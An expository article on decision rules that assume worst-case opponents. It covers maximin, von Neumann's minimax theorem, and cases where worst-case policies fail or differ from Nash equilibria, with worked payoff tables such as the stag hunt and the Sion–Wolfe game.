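# Decision rules that assume other agents will minimise your utility

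## What it means to assume the worst of other agents

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options. Some decision rules rank options by what would happen if every other agent tried to make the decider's result as bad as possible. The best known is maximin, or the worst-case rule, which selects the plan whose worst possible result is best. John von Neumann worked out the reasoning for parlour games in the 1920s, and Abraham Wald applied it to statistics from 1939 on.

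The rule appeals mainly because someone who follows it knows in advance how badly things can go. But other agents usually have no interest in hurting anyone, so someone who assumes the worst may miss out on benefits that others would willingly have provided. Critics therefore claim that players who assume the worst lose to less suspicious ones. Whether this is true depends on the kind of game and on who else is playing.

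### Games, policies and equilibria

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a game as any decision problem in which the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. This covers chess as well as two friends trying to turn up at the same party. Each agent, or player, has a set of actions, and each combination of the players' actions has a utility for each player, a number that measures how much that player wants the result.

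A payoff table sets this out for two players. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives Row's utility first and Column's second. The table below is a version of the stag hunt, a game that *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2003) takes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag, which takes two to bring down, or a hare.

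| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A lone stag hunter gets 0. Hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other does.

A policy is a complete plan for choosing actions (most game theorists say "strategy"). *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs von Neumann's 1928 paper, in which such a plan contains a decision for every situation that could come up during play. Even in chess, each side then makes a single choice, which is the choice of a plan. The stag hunt has only one move, so a pure policy there is just an action. A mixed policy assigns probabilities to several actions. For example, a player could roll a die and hunt stag only on a six. If Row uses policy p and the others use q, then U(p, q) is Row's expected utility, which is the average of Row's numbers in the table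 weighted by how likely p and q make each cell.

A best reply to q is a policy that does at least as well against q as any other policy would. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing policy alone. The idea goes back to a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) developed it at length. The stag hunt has three equilibria. In one, both hunters go for stag, since against a stag hunter stag yields 4 and hare only 3. In another, both go for hare, since stag yields nothing against a hare hunter. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare.

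### The worst-case rule

Put exactly, the worst-case rule is to choose the policy p that maximises the minimum, over the others' choices q, of expected utility:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ U(p,q)$$

The formula works from the inside out. Fix a policy p, search through everything the others could do for whatever leaves Row worst off, and write down what Row then gets. Repeat for every p, and pick the p with the largest number. That number is Row's security level, the highest expected utility Row can guarantee whatever the others do. (Game theorists also speak of the security level of a single policy, meaning the least it can bring.)

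The inner search can be treated as the choice of a minimising opponent, an imagined agent whose only aim is to make Row's utility as low as possible. This opponent knows Row's policy, including its probabilities, but not which action Row will draw from it. If there are several other players, they count as a single opponent acting against Row. Expected utility is an average over the others' actions, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so the minimising opponent never needs to mix and Row only has to check the others' pure policies.

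In the stag hunt, hunting hare gives 3 whatever the other player does, so its security level is 3. Hunting stag gives 4 or 0, so its security level is 0. Mixing doesn't help, because a player who hunts stag with probability s gets 3(1 − s) on average when the other hunts hare, which falls as s rises. The worst-case policy is therefore to hunt hare. The game is the same for the column player, so two worst-case players get 3 each, when both hunting stag would have given them 4 each.

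Suppose instead that a hunter maximises expected utility and assigns probability x to the other hunting stag. Stag pays 4x on average and hare pays 3, so stag is better when x is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects only 2 from stag and will hunt hare without assuming the worst, so hunting hare is not by itself a sign of worst-case thinking. To tell the two hunters apart, one has to change the payoffs. If a shared stag were worth 100, the expected-utility hunter would hunt stag whenever x exceeded 3 per cent, but the worst-case hunter would still hunt hare, because hunting stag alone would still pay 0.

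### When the other player really does gain by hurting you

In a zero-sum game between two players, Row and Column, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so a table needs to show only Row's utilities. Suppose each player names A or B. Row gains 2 if both name A, 1 if both name B, and nothing if they differ.

| Row's utility | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure policy guarantees Row more than 0. If Row instead says A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, Row's expected payoff is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 when Column says A and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 when Column says B. Column can use the same probabilities to hold Row's expected payoff to 2/3 whatever Row does. So 2/3 is the most Row can guarantee and the least Column can hold Row to, and the pair of mixed policies is a Nash equilibrium.

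Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The most that Row can guarantee equals the least to which Column can hold Row. As Kjeldsen describes it, he began by supposing, against the rules of the game, that Column knew Row's choice in advance. Column would answer with whatever was worst for Row, so Row's best option would be the choice with the best worst case. Row can therefore secure that much even against an opponent who has discovered the choice, and the same reasoning applies to Column. With pure policies the two amounts may differ, as they do in the table above, where Row can secure 0 and Column can hold Row only to 1. Von Neumann closed the gap by letting the players choose probabilities for their actions. Émile Borel had written on such games a few years earlier but had not managed to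 prove the theorem. Von Neumann's definition of a game covered everything from roulette to chess, but he could solve only the two-player case.

It follows from the theorem that worst-case policies and equilibrium policies coincide in these games. Let v be the common amount. If both players use worst-case policies, Row gets at least v and Column pays at most v, so exactly v changes hands. Row could not get more than v against Column's policy, and Column could not pay less than v against Row's, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, in any equilibrium Column plays a best reply, which in a zero-sum game is whatever hurts Row most, so Row already gets the worst case of Row's own policy. If some other policy had a better worst case, it would also do better against Column's current policy, and Row would switch. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of this second argument. Nash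 stated in his 1951 paper that the equilibrium points of a two-person zero-sum game are the pairs of opposing "good strategies" that von Neumann's theory had already identified.

Worst-case reasoning is called "Nash-style" because, in a zero-sum game, a player who asks what the opponent will do out of self-interest ends up with the same policies as a player who asks what the worst possible outcome is. These policies are also stable. Wald (1950) observed in *Statistical Decision Functions* that a player whose opponent uses a worst-case policy has no incentive to abandon his own, even after learning what the opponent's policy is.

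Even here, the match between policies doesn't settle what the opponent will actually do. Column gains by hurting Row but may be bad at it. If Column always says A, Row's worst-case mix still earns 2/3, but Row could earn 2 by noticing the habit and always saying A. Game theorists say that a player exploits an opponent when the player earns more than the security level by adapting to the opponent's mistakes or habits. Kjeldsen reports the old complaint that von Neumann's solution is too defensive. The textbook adds that the case for maximin in a zero-sum game depends on Row being confident that Column will find the most damaging reply, which requires that the players can replicate each other's reasoning.

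### When interests are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, the worst-case rule differs from equilibrium reasoning, which is based on what the other agents would do in their own interest. The worst-case rule ignores their interests, so a Row who follows it would make the same choice if the second number were deleted from every cell. Another table from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows the difference.

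| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **R2** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with C2 whatever Row does. A Row who knows Column's utilities can therefore expect C2, and will play R2 and get 2. This pair of moves, R2 and C2, is the game's only equilibrium. Either row alone guarantees Row only 1, but an even mix of the two guarantees an average of 1.5, so a Row who assumes the worst tosses a coin. Against a Column who plays C2, Row then averages 1.5 instead of the 2 that R2 would give. Row gives up half a point to guard against C1, which a Column with these utilities has no reason to play.

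Nash's 1951 paper includes a harsher case, though he did not present it as a criticism. Two players each get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't, so their interests coincide completely. The game has two equilibria in which they match for certain and a third in which each tosses a fair coin. Nash remarked that the policies in the third have maximin and minimax properties. The coin toss is the worst-case policy because it guarantees an expected −4.5, while either pure choice risks −10. Two worst-case players with identical interests can therefore expect to lose 4.5 each, when settling on either option would have given them 1 each. However, strangers with no shared way of telling the two options apart could not do any better.

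In that example and in the stag hunt, the worst-case policies form a poor equilibrium, but worst-case policies don't always form an equilibrium at all. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who swerves loses at most 1, while one who goes straight may lose 10, so two worst-case drivers both swerve. This is not an equilibrium, because either driver would rather go straight if they knew the other would swerve. But departing from equilibrium does not always leave worst-case players worse off. Here each driver gets 0, slightly better than the −0.1 they would average in the mixed equilibrium, where each swerves nine times in ten and they occasionally crash.

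### Hostility, as-if hostility and guarantees

People may mean quite different things by "assuming the worst of others", and they tend to switch between these meanings when arguing about the worst-case rule.

Assuming the worst of other agents may mean believing that they are in fact hostile. This is true by definition in a zero-sum game, at least in the sense that the other player gains whenever the decider loses, but it is false in the stag hunt. A hunter who abandons a partner for a hare gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4, so doing it out of spite would leave the hunter worse off too.

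Assuming the worst of other agents can also mean acting as if they were hostile, whatever they are really like. The classic example is Wald's approach to statistics. A statistician has to choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from data without knowing the true distribution that the data come from. Wald studied worst-case solutions to this problem in a 1939 paper and connected them to von Neumann's theory of games in 1945. He treated the problem as a zero-sum game in which Nature chooses the distribution, the experimenter chooses the procedure, and Nature's payoff is the experimenter's risk (the expected loss, including the cost of the experiment). Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did. He added that game theory would remain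 fundamental to statistics even for readers who rejected this attitude, because it leads to results about which procedures can be improved on without increasing the risk under any distribution.

An agent may also assume the worst because it wants a guarantee, which requires no view about the others. A hunter may believe that her partner is friendly and will very probably hunt stag, and still choose hare to be sure of dinner. The payoff table guarantees her at least 3 from hare, whatever her partner's intentions. Skyrms describes the stag hunt as a pull between risk and mutual benefit, and this hunter gives all the weight to risk.

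Different evidence bears on each of these. Proof that most people are cooperative would refute the claim that they are hostile, but it wouldn't change the mind of the hunter who wants a guarantee. If she learns that stag hunters eat better on average, she learns how much she gives up for her guarantee, and she may accept that loss. The advice to act as if others were hostile is more open to refutation, because it depends on how well players who follow it do against the opponents they actually meet, compared with players who form a view of those opponents and choose a best reply to it.

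## When a worst-case policy exists, is uniform, or is undefined

A player following the worst-case rule chooses the policy with the highest guarantee. If each player has finitely many actions and may randomise, such a policy always exists, though there may be more than one. If a player cannot randomise, or can choose among infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy, or all policies may be equally good.

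### What the opponent sees

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and Column wants them to differ. With pure policies, the player who sees the other's coin before choosing gets the outcome they want. If Column chooses second, Column shows the opposite side and Row gets 0. If Row chooses second, Row copies Column's coin and gets 1.

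Now suppose Row tosses the coin, and Column knows this but cannot see how it lands. Whatever Column shows, Row matches it half the time, so Row's expected utility is 1/2. If Row favoured one side even slightly, Column would show the other and Row would average less than 1/2. So 1/2 is the most Row can guarantee against an opponent who knows Row's policy. Column can also hold Row to 1/2 by tossing a coin, even if Row knows about it. Once both players can randomise, moving second is no longer an advantage.

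Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ U(p,q)\;=\;\min_{q}\ \max_{p}\ U(p,q)$$

Here p ranges over Row's mixed policies and q over Column's. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) interprets the two sides as two orders of play. On the left, Row commits first and Column replies, knowing Row's policy "but not its realization". On the right, Column commits first and Row replies. Game theorists call the amount common to both sides the value of the game.

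The outcome in these two scenarios depends on what Column knows, not on when Column moves. If Column moves at the same time as Row but can predict how Row's coin will land, Column can hold Row to 0, just as if Column had seen the coin.

### Why the two amounts agree

Row can never guarantee itself more utility than Column can hold it to. If one of Row's policies guaranteed 5 and one of Column's held Row to 4, playing them against each other would give Row at least 5 and at most 4, which is impossible.

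It is harder to show that the two amounts are equal. Suppose Column has only two actions. Each of Row's policies then corresponds to a point on a graph. The horizontal coordinate is Row's expected utility if Column takes the first action, and the vertical coordinate is Row's expected utility if Column takes the second. Row's pure policies are a few scattered points, and the mixed policies fill in the polygon whose corners are the outermost of these points.

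Let v be Row's security level. No point of the polygon has both coordinates above v, because otherwise Row could guarantee more than v. The polygon therefore doesn't overlap the region above and to the right of the point (v, v). Both shapes are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a straight line can always separate two convex shapes that don't overlap. This line has to pass through (v, v) without cutting into the region, so it consists of the points (x, y) with q₁x + q₂y = v, for some non-negative weights q₁ and q₂ that sum to 1. Column can use these weights as the probabilities of its two actions. Row's expected utility from any policy is then q₁x + q₂y, which is at most v everywhere in the polygon, so Column can hold Row to v. If Column has more than two actions, the graph has more dimensions but the argument is the same.

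In matching pennies, Row's pure policies are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mixed policies are the segment between them. The point with the best worst case is (1/2, 1/2), and the dividing line through it has weights 1/2 and 1/2. Without mixed policies, Row would have only the two end points, which do not form a convex set, and the argument would fail. The convexity of the two sets of choices also plays a key role in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025), which proves a more general theorem for undergraduates.

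The theorem has other proofs. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* derives the hard half from Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities closely related to the dividing line. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) presents a proof by Loomis, by induction on the size of the table. If one of Row's actions does strictly worse than Row's best reply to Column's best policy, Loomis deletes it. The deletion can't help Column. If Column had a better policy in the smaller game, a small enough shift towards it would also improve on Column's best policy in the full game, because the deleted action would still be worse than Row's best reply. Repeating such deletions for either player eventually leaves a table in which no action falls short, and there the two amounts plainly agree.

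Linear programming also gives a practical method for finding a worst-case policy. The variables are the probabilities of Row's actions and a number v, and the goal is to maximise v subject to Row's expected utility being at least v against each of Column's actions. Standard software solves such problems even for large tables.

### When the best policy is uniform

A uniform policy gives every action the same probability. It is the worst-case policy in matching pennies because the game is symmetric. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged.

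More generally, the uniform policy is worst-case optimal if, for any two of Row's actions, some relabelling that leaves the game unchanged maps one to the other. A relabelling consists of a permutation σ of Row's actions and a permutation τ of Column's. It leaves the game unchanged if u(σ(a), τ(b)) = u(a, b) for every action a of Row's and b of Column's, where u is Row's utility.

To see why, let p be any policy that achieves the security level v. Every relabelled version of p also guarantees v, because each reply to it gives the same payoff as the correspondingly relabelled reply to p. The average of all these versions guarantees v too, since against any reply it earns the average of their payoffs, each of which is at least v. Relabelling the averaged policy only reorders the versions being averaged, so the policy stays the same. It must therefore give equal probability to any two actions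 that a relabelling connects. Since every action is connected to every other, the averaged policy is uniform.

Both players' actions have to be relabelled together, because if Row alone swapped heads and tails, every match would become a mismatch. However, only Row's utilities have to stay the same after the relabelling, because the worst-case rule ignores Column's. This is why the players in Nash's matching game toss coins under the worst-case rule even though their interests coincide.

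The symmetry disappears if a match on heads is worth more than a match on tails.

| Row's utility | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

If Row shows heads with probability h, Row expects 3h when Column shows heads and 1 − h when Column shows tails. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at h = 1/4, so the value is 3/4. An even mix would guarantee only 1/2. Row should show heads less often than tails, even though a match on heads pays more, because if Row showed heads more than a quarter of the time, the minimising opponent would always show tails and Row would never collect the 3.

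Many games have some symmetry, but not enough to make the whole policy uniform. Suppose Column hides in one of the four corners of a square or in its centre, and Row searches one place. Row scores 1 for finding Column in a corner, 2 for finding Column in the centre, and 0 otherwise. Rotating the square can move any corner to any other corner, but not to the centre. Both players can therefore treat "a corner at random" as a single action, which reduces the five-by-five payoff table to two-by-two. If both choose a random corner, they pick the same one a quarter of the time, so that cell is 1/4. The cell where both choose the centre is 2, and the other two cells are 0. Row should search a random corner with probability 8/9 and the centre with probability 1/9, which guarantees an expected score of 2/9. Pearson (1982) worked out this method for zero-sum games in general, showed how to recover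 optimal policies for the original game from the smaller one, and applied the method to a simplified version of the board game Mastermind.

The symmetry argument does not rule out other optimal policies. If each player picks one of four cards, two red and two black, and Row wins when the colours match, then picking all four cards equally often is optimal, but so is tossing a coin between a particular red card and a particular black one. The uniform policy may also score poorly, even when it is optimal. In matching pennies it wins only half the time even against someone who always shows heads, which is a handicap in a tournament where others score more against weak players.

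### What it costs to ban randomisation

In matching pennies, each pure action guarantees 0, so a player who cannot randomise has no reason under the worst-case rule to prefer either one. In other games the rule selects a single action, but a poor one.

| Row's utility | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 3 | 0 |
| **R2** | 0 | 3 |
| **R3** | 1 | 1 |

The pure version of the rule selects R3, which guarantees 1, while R1 and R2 guarantee nothing. But an even mix of R1 and R2 guarantees 1.5. Moving probability r from this mix to R3 lowers the guarantee to 1.5 − 0.5r, so a worst-case player who can randomise never uses R3.

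Which version is right depends on what the opponent can find out. If Column sees Row's action before moving, tossing a coin between R1 and R2 always gives Row 0, and R3 is the best Row can do. A player who considers only pure actions is in effect planning for this better-informed opponent, which is sensible if the player cannot randomise in secret. Otherwise, the player gives up half a point in this game, in addition to whatever they lose by assuming hostility.

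### Guarantees that a player can approach but not reach

Suppose a player can name any number below 1 and receives that number whatever anyone else does. Naming 0.9 guarantees 0.9, but naming 0.99 guarantees more, and there is a better choice than any number the player names. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. There is therefore no worst-case policy, even though the payoffs the player can guarantee have an upper limit of 1.

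Mathematicians mark the difference by writing "sup" (supremum, the lowest number that no guarantee exceeds) instead of "max" when a player may not be able to reach the limit, and "inf" instead of "min" in the same way. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the players' best guarantees are equal and both players can reach them. If the guarantees are equal only as limits that neither player can reach, the game has a value but no equilibrium.

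This is the mildest way for the rule to fail. The player who names 0.999 gives up at most a thousandth, and can reduce that loss by naming a higher number. Holzman defines a looser kind of value for such games, an amount that each player can secure to within any positive margin of error.

### When every policy has the same worst case

In the larger number game, each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. In Holzman's version, Row gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins ties, although the tie rule doesn't affect the argument. Wald had described a version with draws in 1945.

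If Row picks at random from the first million numbers, Column can name a million and one. If Row's policy puts some probability on arbitrarily large numbers, Column can still name a number so large that Row's chance of reaching it is as small as Column likes. Row's worst case is therefore 0 under every policy, pure or mixed. If Column has to commit first, Row can win with a probability as close to 1 as Row likes. The two orders of play give 0 and 1, the largest gap possible with these payoffs.

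Under the worst-case rule, naming 1 and naming a trillion are equally good, because Column can always name a larger number. This is hard to accept, since a trillion beats every number that 1 beats and many more. An actual opponent names a particular number, which a trillion is more likely to exceed than 1 is.

The same thing can happen if there is no limit to how low utility can go. Suppose that Row chooses between a job that pays 10 and a job that pays 1, and that Column can then impose a fine of any size. The first job is better by 9 whatever the fine, but neither has a finite worst case. But if there is a third job that Column cannot fine, the rule selects it, however badly it pays and however unlikely the fines are.

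A tie can also arise in the simplest finite game, if the opponent has one action that ruins everything.

| Row's utility | Ordinary | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −100 |
| **B** | 1 | −100 |

Every policy guarantees −100 here, including every mix of A and B. The minimax theorem holds and the value is −100, but every policy is a worst-case policy, so the rule is useless for choosing between them. If B led to −99 in the disaster instead, B would be the only worst-case policy, and Row would get 9 less in ordinary circumstances in order to get 1 more in the disaster.

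This may be the most common failure outside textbooks. Almost any driver could kill you whichever route you take, and a neighbour could burn down your house whatever colour you paint it. If the worst-case rule counts such actions as possible, it either ranks all your options equally or chooses between them based on small differences between catastrophes.

### A game in which moving second always helps

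Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that has a gap between the two orders of play even though both players choose from an ordinary interval of numbers and no payoff is larger than 1. Row chooses x and Column chooses y, both from 0 to 1 inclusive, and Row's utility is

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12\\ \;\;\,1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

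Column gets the negative of this amount. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) explain the game in *All Games Have Equilibria* as a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between them, and x and y are the amounts sent to the first. Column already has half a unit at the second. The larger force at each battlefield takes it. Row can never take both, and gets 1 for taking one, −1 for losing both, and 0 for losing one and drawing the other.

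Row can guarantee at most 1/3. Row achieves this by choosing x = 0 with probability 1/3 and x = 1 with probability 2/3, a simple policy given in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026). If Column picks a number strictly between 0 and 1/2, Row loses 1 when x = 0 and gains 1 when x = 1, which averages 1/3. If Column picks 1, Row gains 1 when x = 0 and draws when x = 1, which also averages 1/3. Every other reply is better for Row.

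However, the lowest limit that Column can guarantee on Row's average payoff is 3/7, by choosing 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. The game therefore has a lower value of 1/3 and an upper value of 3/7, and neither player can guarantee getting the difference of 2/21. If both players use the policies just given, Row averages 3/7. Column would then do better to stop choosing 1/2, which would bring Row down to 1/3. But Row could answer any new policy of Column's with one that earns about 3/7 or more, and the players could keep changing policies in this way forever.

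As Aspect and Ewerhart explain, the outcome depends on who can get closest to 1/2 while staying below it. If both players choose numbers just under 1/2, the one with the larger number gains 1 from the other, so the game contains a copy of the larger number game just below 1/2. Unlike the larger number game, this one has worst-case policies, and Row can use one to guarantee 1/3. But Row can't justify that policy by arguing that it is also what one would play in equilibrium, because the game has no equilibrium. It doesn't even have approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than some tiny amount by switching. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a theorem by Tijs that a two-player zero-sum game has approximate equilibria of every degree of precision if and only if it has a value.

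Real armies consist of whole soldiers, so one way to try to avoid the trouble is to limit the players to finitely many numbers. Aspect and Ewerhart did this with evenly spaced grids and always got a definite value, but not always the same one. The value is 2/5 if the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps (at least four). It is 3/7 if the number of steps is odd, because no two grid points are then exactly 1/2 apart and some of the draws disappear. Adjusting the payoffs to restore those draws gives 2/5 if the adjustment is neutral, 1/3 if it favours Column and 1/2 if it favours Row. The value of 1/2 is higher than anything Row could hope for in the original game when both players plan well. None of these values depends on how fine the grid is.

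A policy that is optimal on the grid may also do badly in the continuous game. With an even number of steps, Row should choose 0 with probability 1/5, the grid point just below 1/2 with probability 1/5, and 1 with probability 3/5. As the grid gets finer, the middle choice approaches 1/2. But if Row played 0, 1/2 and 1 with these probabilities in the continuous game, Row would be guaranteed only 1/5, because Column could reply with 1.

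A small change to Column's head start is also enough to give the game a value. For head starts strictly between 1/3 and 1, the game lacks a value only at exactly 1/2. The value is 1/2 below that point and 1/3 above it. So the example refutes the claim that zero-sum games always have a value, but it gives little reason to expect games without one to come up often in practice.

### Conditions that rule out the failures

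Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed policies if every player's set of actions is compact and the payoffs are jointly continuous. He also required the sets to be Hausdorff, a technical condition that every set of numbers meets. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points and limits. Payoffs are jointly continuous if small simultaneous changes in the players' choices never make them jump. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means the value is the same in either order of play, and both players have policies that reach it. Khan and colleagues credit Ville with an earlier version, from 1938, for zero-sum games in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1.

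The numbers below 1 are not a compact set because they leave out 1, and the whole numbers are not one because they have no upper limit. Sion and Wolfe's players choose from compact sets, but the payoff is discontinuous, jumping from −1 to 1 as one number passes the other. Glicksberg's conditions also rule out unlimited losses, since a continuous payoff on compact sets is always bounded. They don't rule out a game in which the opponent can always impose the same disaster, because that game is finite and every finite game meets the conditions. They also don't help a player who isn't allowed to randomise.

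A game can violate Glicksberg's conditions and still have a value. The Sion–Wolfe game would have one if all its draws went to the same player, even though its payoffs would still jump. Holzman found an exact condition for games that can end only in a win for Row or a win for Column. Such a game has a value, and keeps having one whichever actions are deleted, if and only if no deletion turns it into the larger number game, in which each player can always outbid the other. So if the two orders disagree in a game of this class, that game contains the larger number game.

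Most decisions are safer than these examples suggest. If a player has finitely many actions and bounded utility, a policy with the best guarantee always exists, even if the other players have infinitely many actions. This is because the possible mixes of finitely many actions form a compact set, and the guarantee cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of mixes. Aspect and Ewerhart use a 1958 theorem by Peck to show that the Sion–Wolfe game has a value whenever either player must choose from a finite grid. When the grid has an even number of steps (at least four), the value is 1/3 if only Row is restricted to it and 3/7 if only Column is, so the unrestricted player gains.

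### Repairs and what they assume

One natural way to break a tie is to compare the next-worst cases. In the table with the disaster, A and B have the same lowest result, but the next-lowest is 10 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. This works only if there is a right way to count cases. Suppose A gives 0 if Column goes out and 2 if Column stays in, while B gives 1 if Column goes out and 0 if Column stays in. Both have a worst case of 0, and A has the better second-worst. But if going out by the front door and going out by the back door are listed as separate cases, A's results become 0, 0 and 2, and B's become 1, 1 and 0. The second-lowest result is now 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher, although nobody's situation has changed.

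A more cautious tie-breaker rejects an action only if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. It requires no counting, and it settles both the disaster and the unlimited fine. But it cannot choose between heads and tails in matching pennies, and neither can comparing next-worst cases. In the larger-number game, it rejects every number in favour of the next. Comparing next-worst cases also fails there, because each number loses to infinitely many others and the comparison never gets past the losses.

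A player can also settle for a policy whose guarantee is nearly the best. This solves the problem with the numbers below 1, provided the player is willing to specify how small a loss must be to ignore it. It doesn't help in the larger number game, where every policy already has the best guarantee, or in the Sion–Wolfe game, where the player can already reach the best guarantee.

Khan and colleagues propose changing what counts as a mixed policy. An ordinary probability distribution over the whole numbers gives each number some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Khan and colleagues require probabilities to add up only across finitely many separate possibilities. A player can then give each whole number probability 0 and the set of all whole numbers probability 1, which amounts to naming a number larger than any that one could specify. They prove that every game with bounded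 utilities has an equilibrium when players can use such policies.

But such policies may make payoffs indeterminate. If both players in the larger number game use one, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, then any expected payoff from −1 to 1 is consistent with the probabilities. Khan and colleagues narrow this range to three values by considering only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite games. The payoff is then 0 if the players are equally good at naming large numbers, and otherwise 1 for whoever is better at it. In the Sion–Wolfe game, they find one equilibrium in which Row's expected payoff is 2/5 and another in which it is 1/3. The second applies when Column can get closer to 1/2 than Row can. In their view, an infinite game is not fully specified until the modeller says which large finite sets it stands for.

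Aspect and Ewerhart object that changes of this sort "do not constitute a solution to the original game". This is a strong objection for someone who wants a guarantee, because a policy whose payoff depends on who can name larger numbers guarantees nothing until that is specified. If Row does know what both players can actually choose, Row can solve the finite game without the new probabilities.

The remaining option is to restrict the opponent. If Column can name no number above a thousand, Row can name a thousand and be sure to win under Holzman's rule for ties. But this guarantee fails if Column can in fact name a thousand and one. Parthasarathy showed in 1970 that games like Sion and Wolfe's have a value if one player must spread probability smoothly over the interval, without concentrating it on single numbers. This is a strong assumption about an opponent who would gain by breaking it.

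Restricting the opponent's options also deals with disasters. If Row leaves the disaster out of the table, A guarantees 10 and B guarantees 1, so Row chooses A. These are still guarantees if Row leaves it out because Column is physically unable to cause it. More often, though, people ignore what their neighbours could do to them because the neighbours have no reason to do it. That reasoning relies on what other agents want, which the worst-case rule disregards.

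## What the theorems guarantee when interests are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, a player who assumes the worst case is still guaranteed at least the security level, but may miss out on a higher payoff. Game theorists usually measure this possible loss by comparing the security level with what the player would earn in a Nash equilibrium.

### Equilibrium never pays less than the security level

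Suppose Row and Column are in equilibrium and Row's security level is v. Row has a worst-case policy that would earn at least v against any policy of Column's, including the one Column is using. Row's equilibrium policy is a best reply to Column's, so it earns at least as much as the worst-case policy would, and therefore at least v. The argument doesn't depend on Column's utilities, so it holds in any game, and it also works if Row faces several players.

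So no policy can guarantee Row more than an equilibrium gives. But players who aim for an equilibrium can still earn less than players who play safe. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that the security level is only a minimum, and that a worst-case player often earns more. If Row aims for an equilibrium, Row gets the equilibrium payoff when the others play their parts, but may get less than the security level when they don't.

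Hargreaves Heap and Seven illustrate this with a game in which each player has five actions. In one equilibrium both players choose y and get 4 and 2, and in the other both choose z and get 3 and 5. If one chooses y and the other z, both get 0. Two players who want to reach an equilibrium, but have no way to agree on which, might each pick y or z with equal probability. They would then average 1.75 each. Either could have guaranteed 2 by choosing a third action, x, and if both choose x they get 3 and 12.

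This kind of failure cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if each player in such a game picks a policy from a different equilibrium, the two policies still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs. In other games, only worst-case policies are interchangeable in a similar way, because each player gets at least their security level whichever of these policies the players choose. Worst-case policies are also easier to find, since linear programming is enough, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding mixed equilibria, even with two players.

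In *Value and Equilibrium*, Sorin (2022) concludes that equilibrium does not simply extend zero-sum theory to other games. Each player can secure the value of a zero-sum game on their own, but an equilibrium requires everyone to know what the others are supposed to do.

### A game in which playing safe seems to cost nothing

In some games the security level is exactly what the equilibrium pays.

| | Left | Right |
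|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The only equilibrium here is for each player to choose an action by tossing a fair coin. Row then averages 3 from either Top or Bottom, and Column averages 3 from either Left or Right.

Row's coin toss doesn't guarantee 3, however, because it earns Row only 2 if Column plays Right. Row can guarantee an expected payoff of 3 by playing Top with probability 3/4, which earns 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3 against Left and 3/4 × 4 = 3 against Right. Column can likewise guarantee 3 by playing Left with probability 1/4.

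The worst-case policy is attractive because it guarantees Row the equilibrium payoff whatever Column does. Relying on Column would be risky here, because Column has no particular reason to toss a coin. When Row tosses one, Column gets 3 from either Left or Right, so it could play Right every time without reducing its own payoff. Row would then get a third less than the equilibrium payoff.

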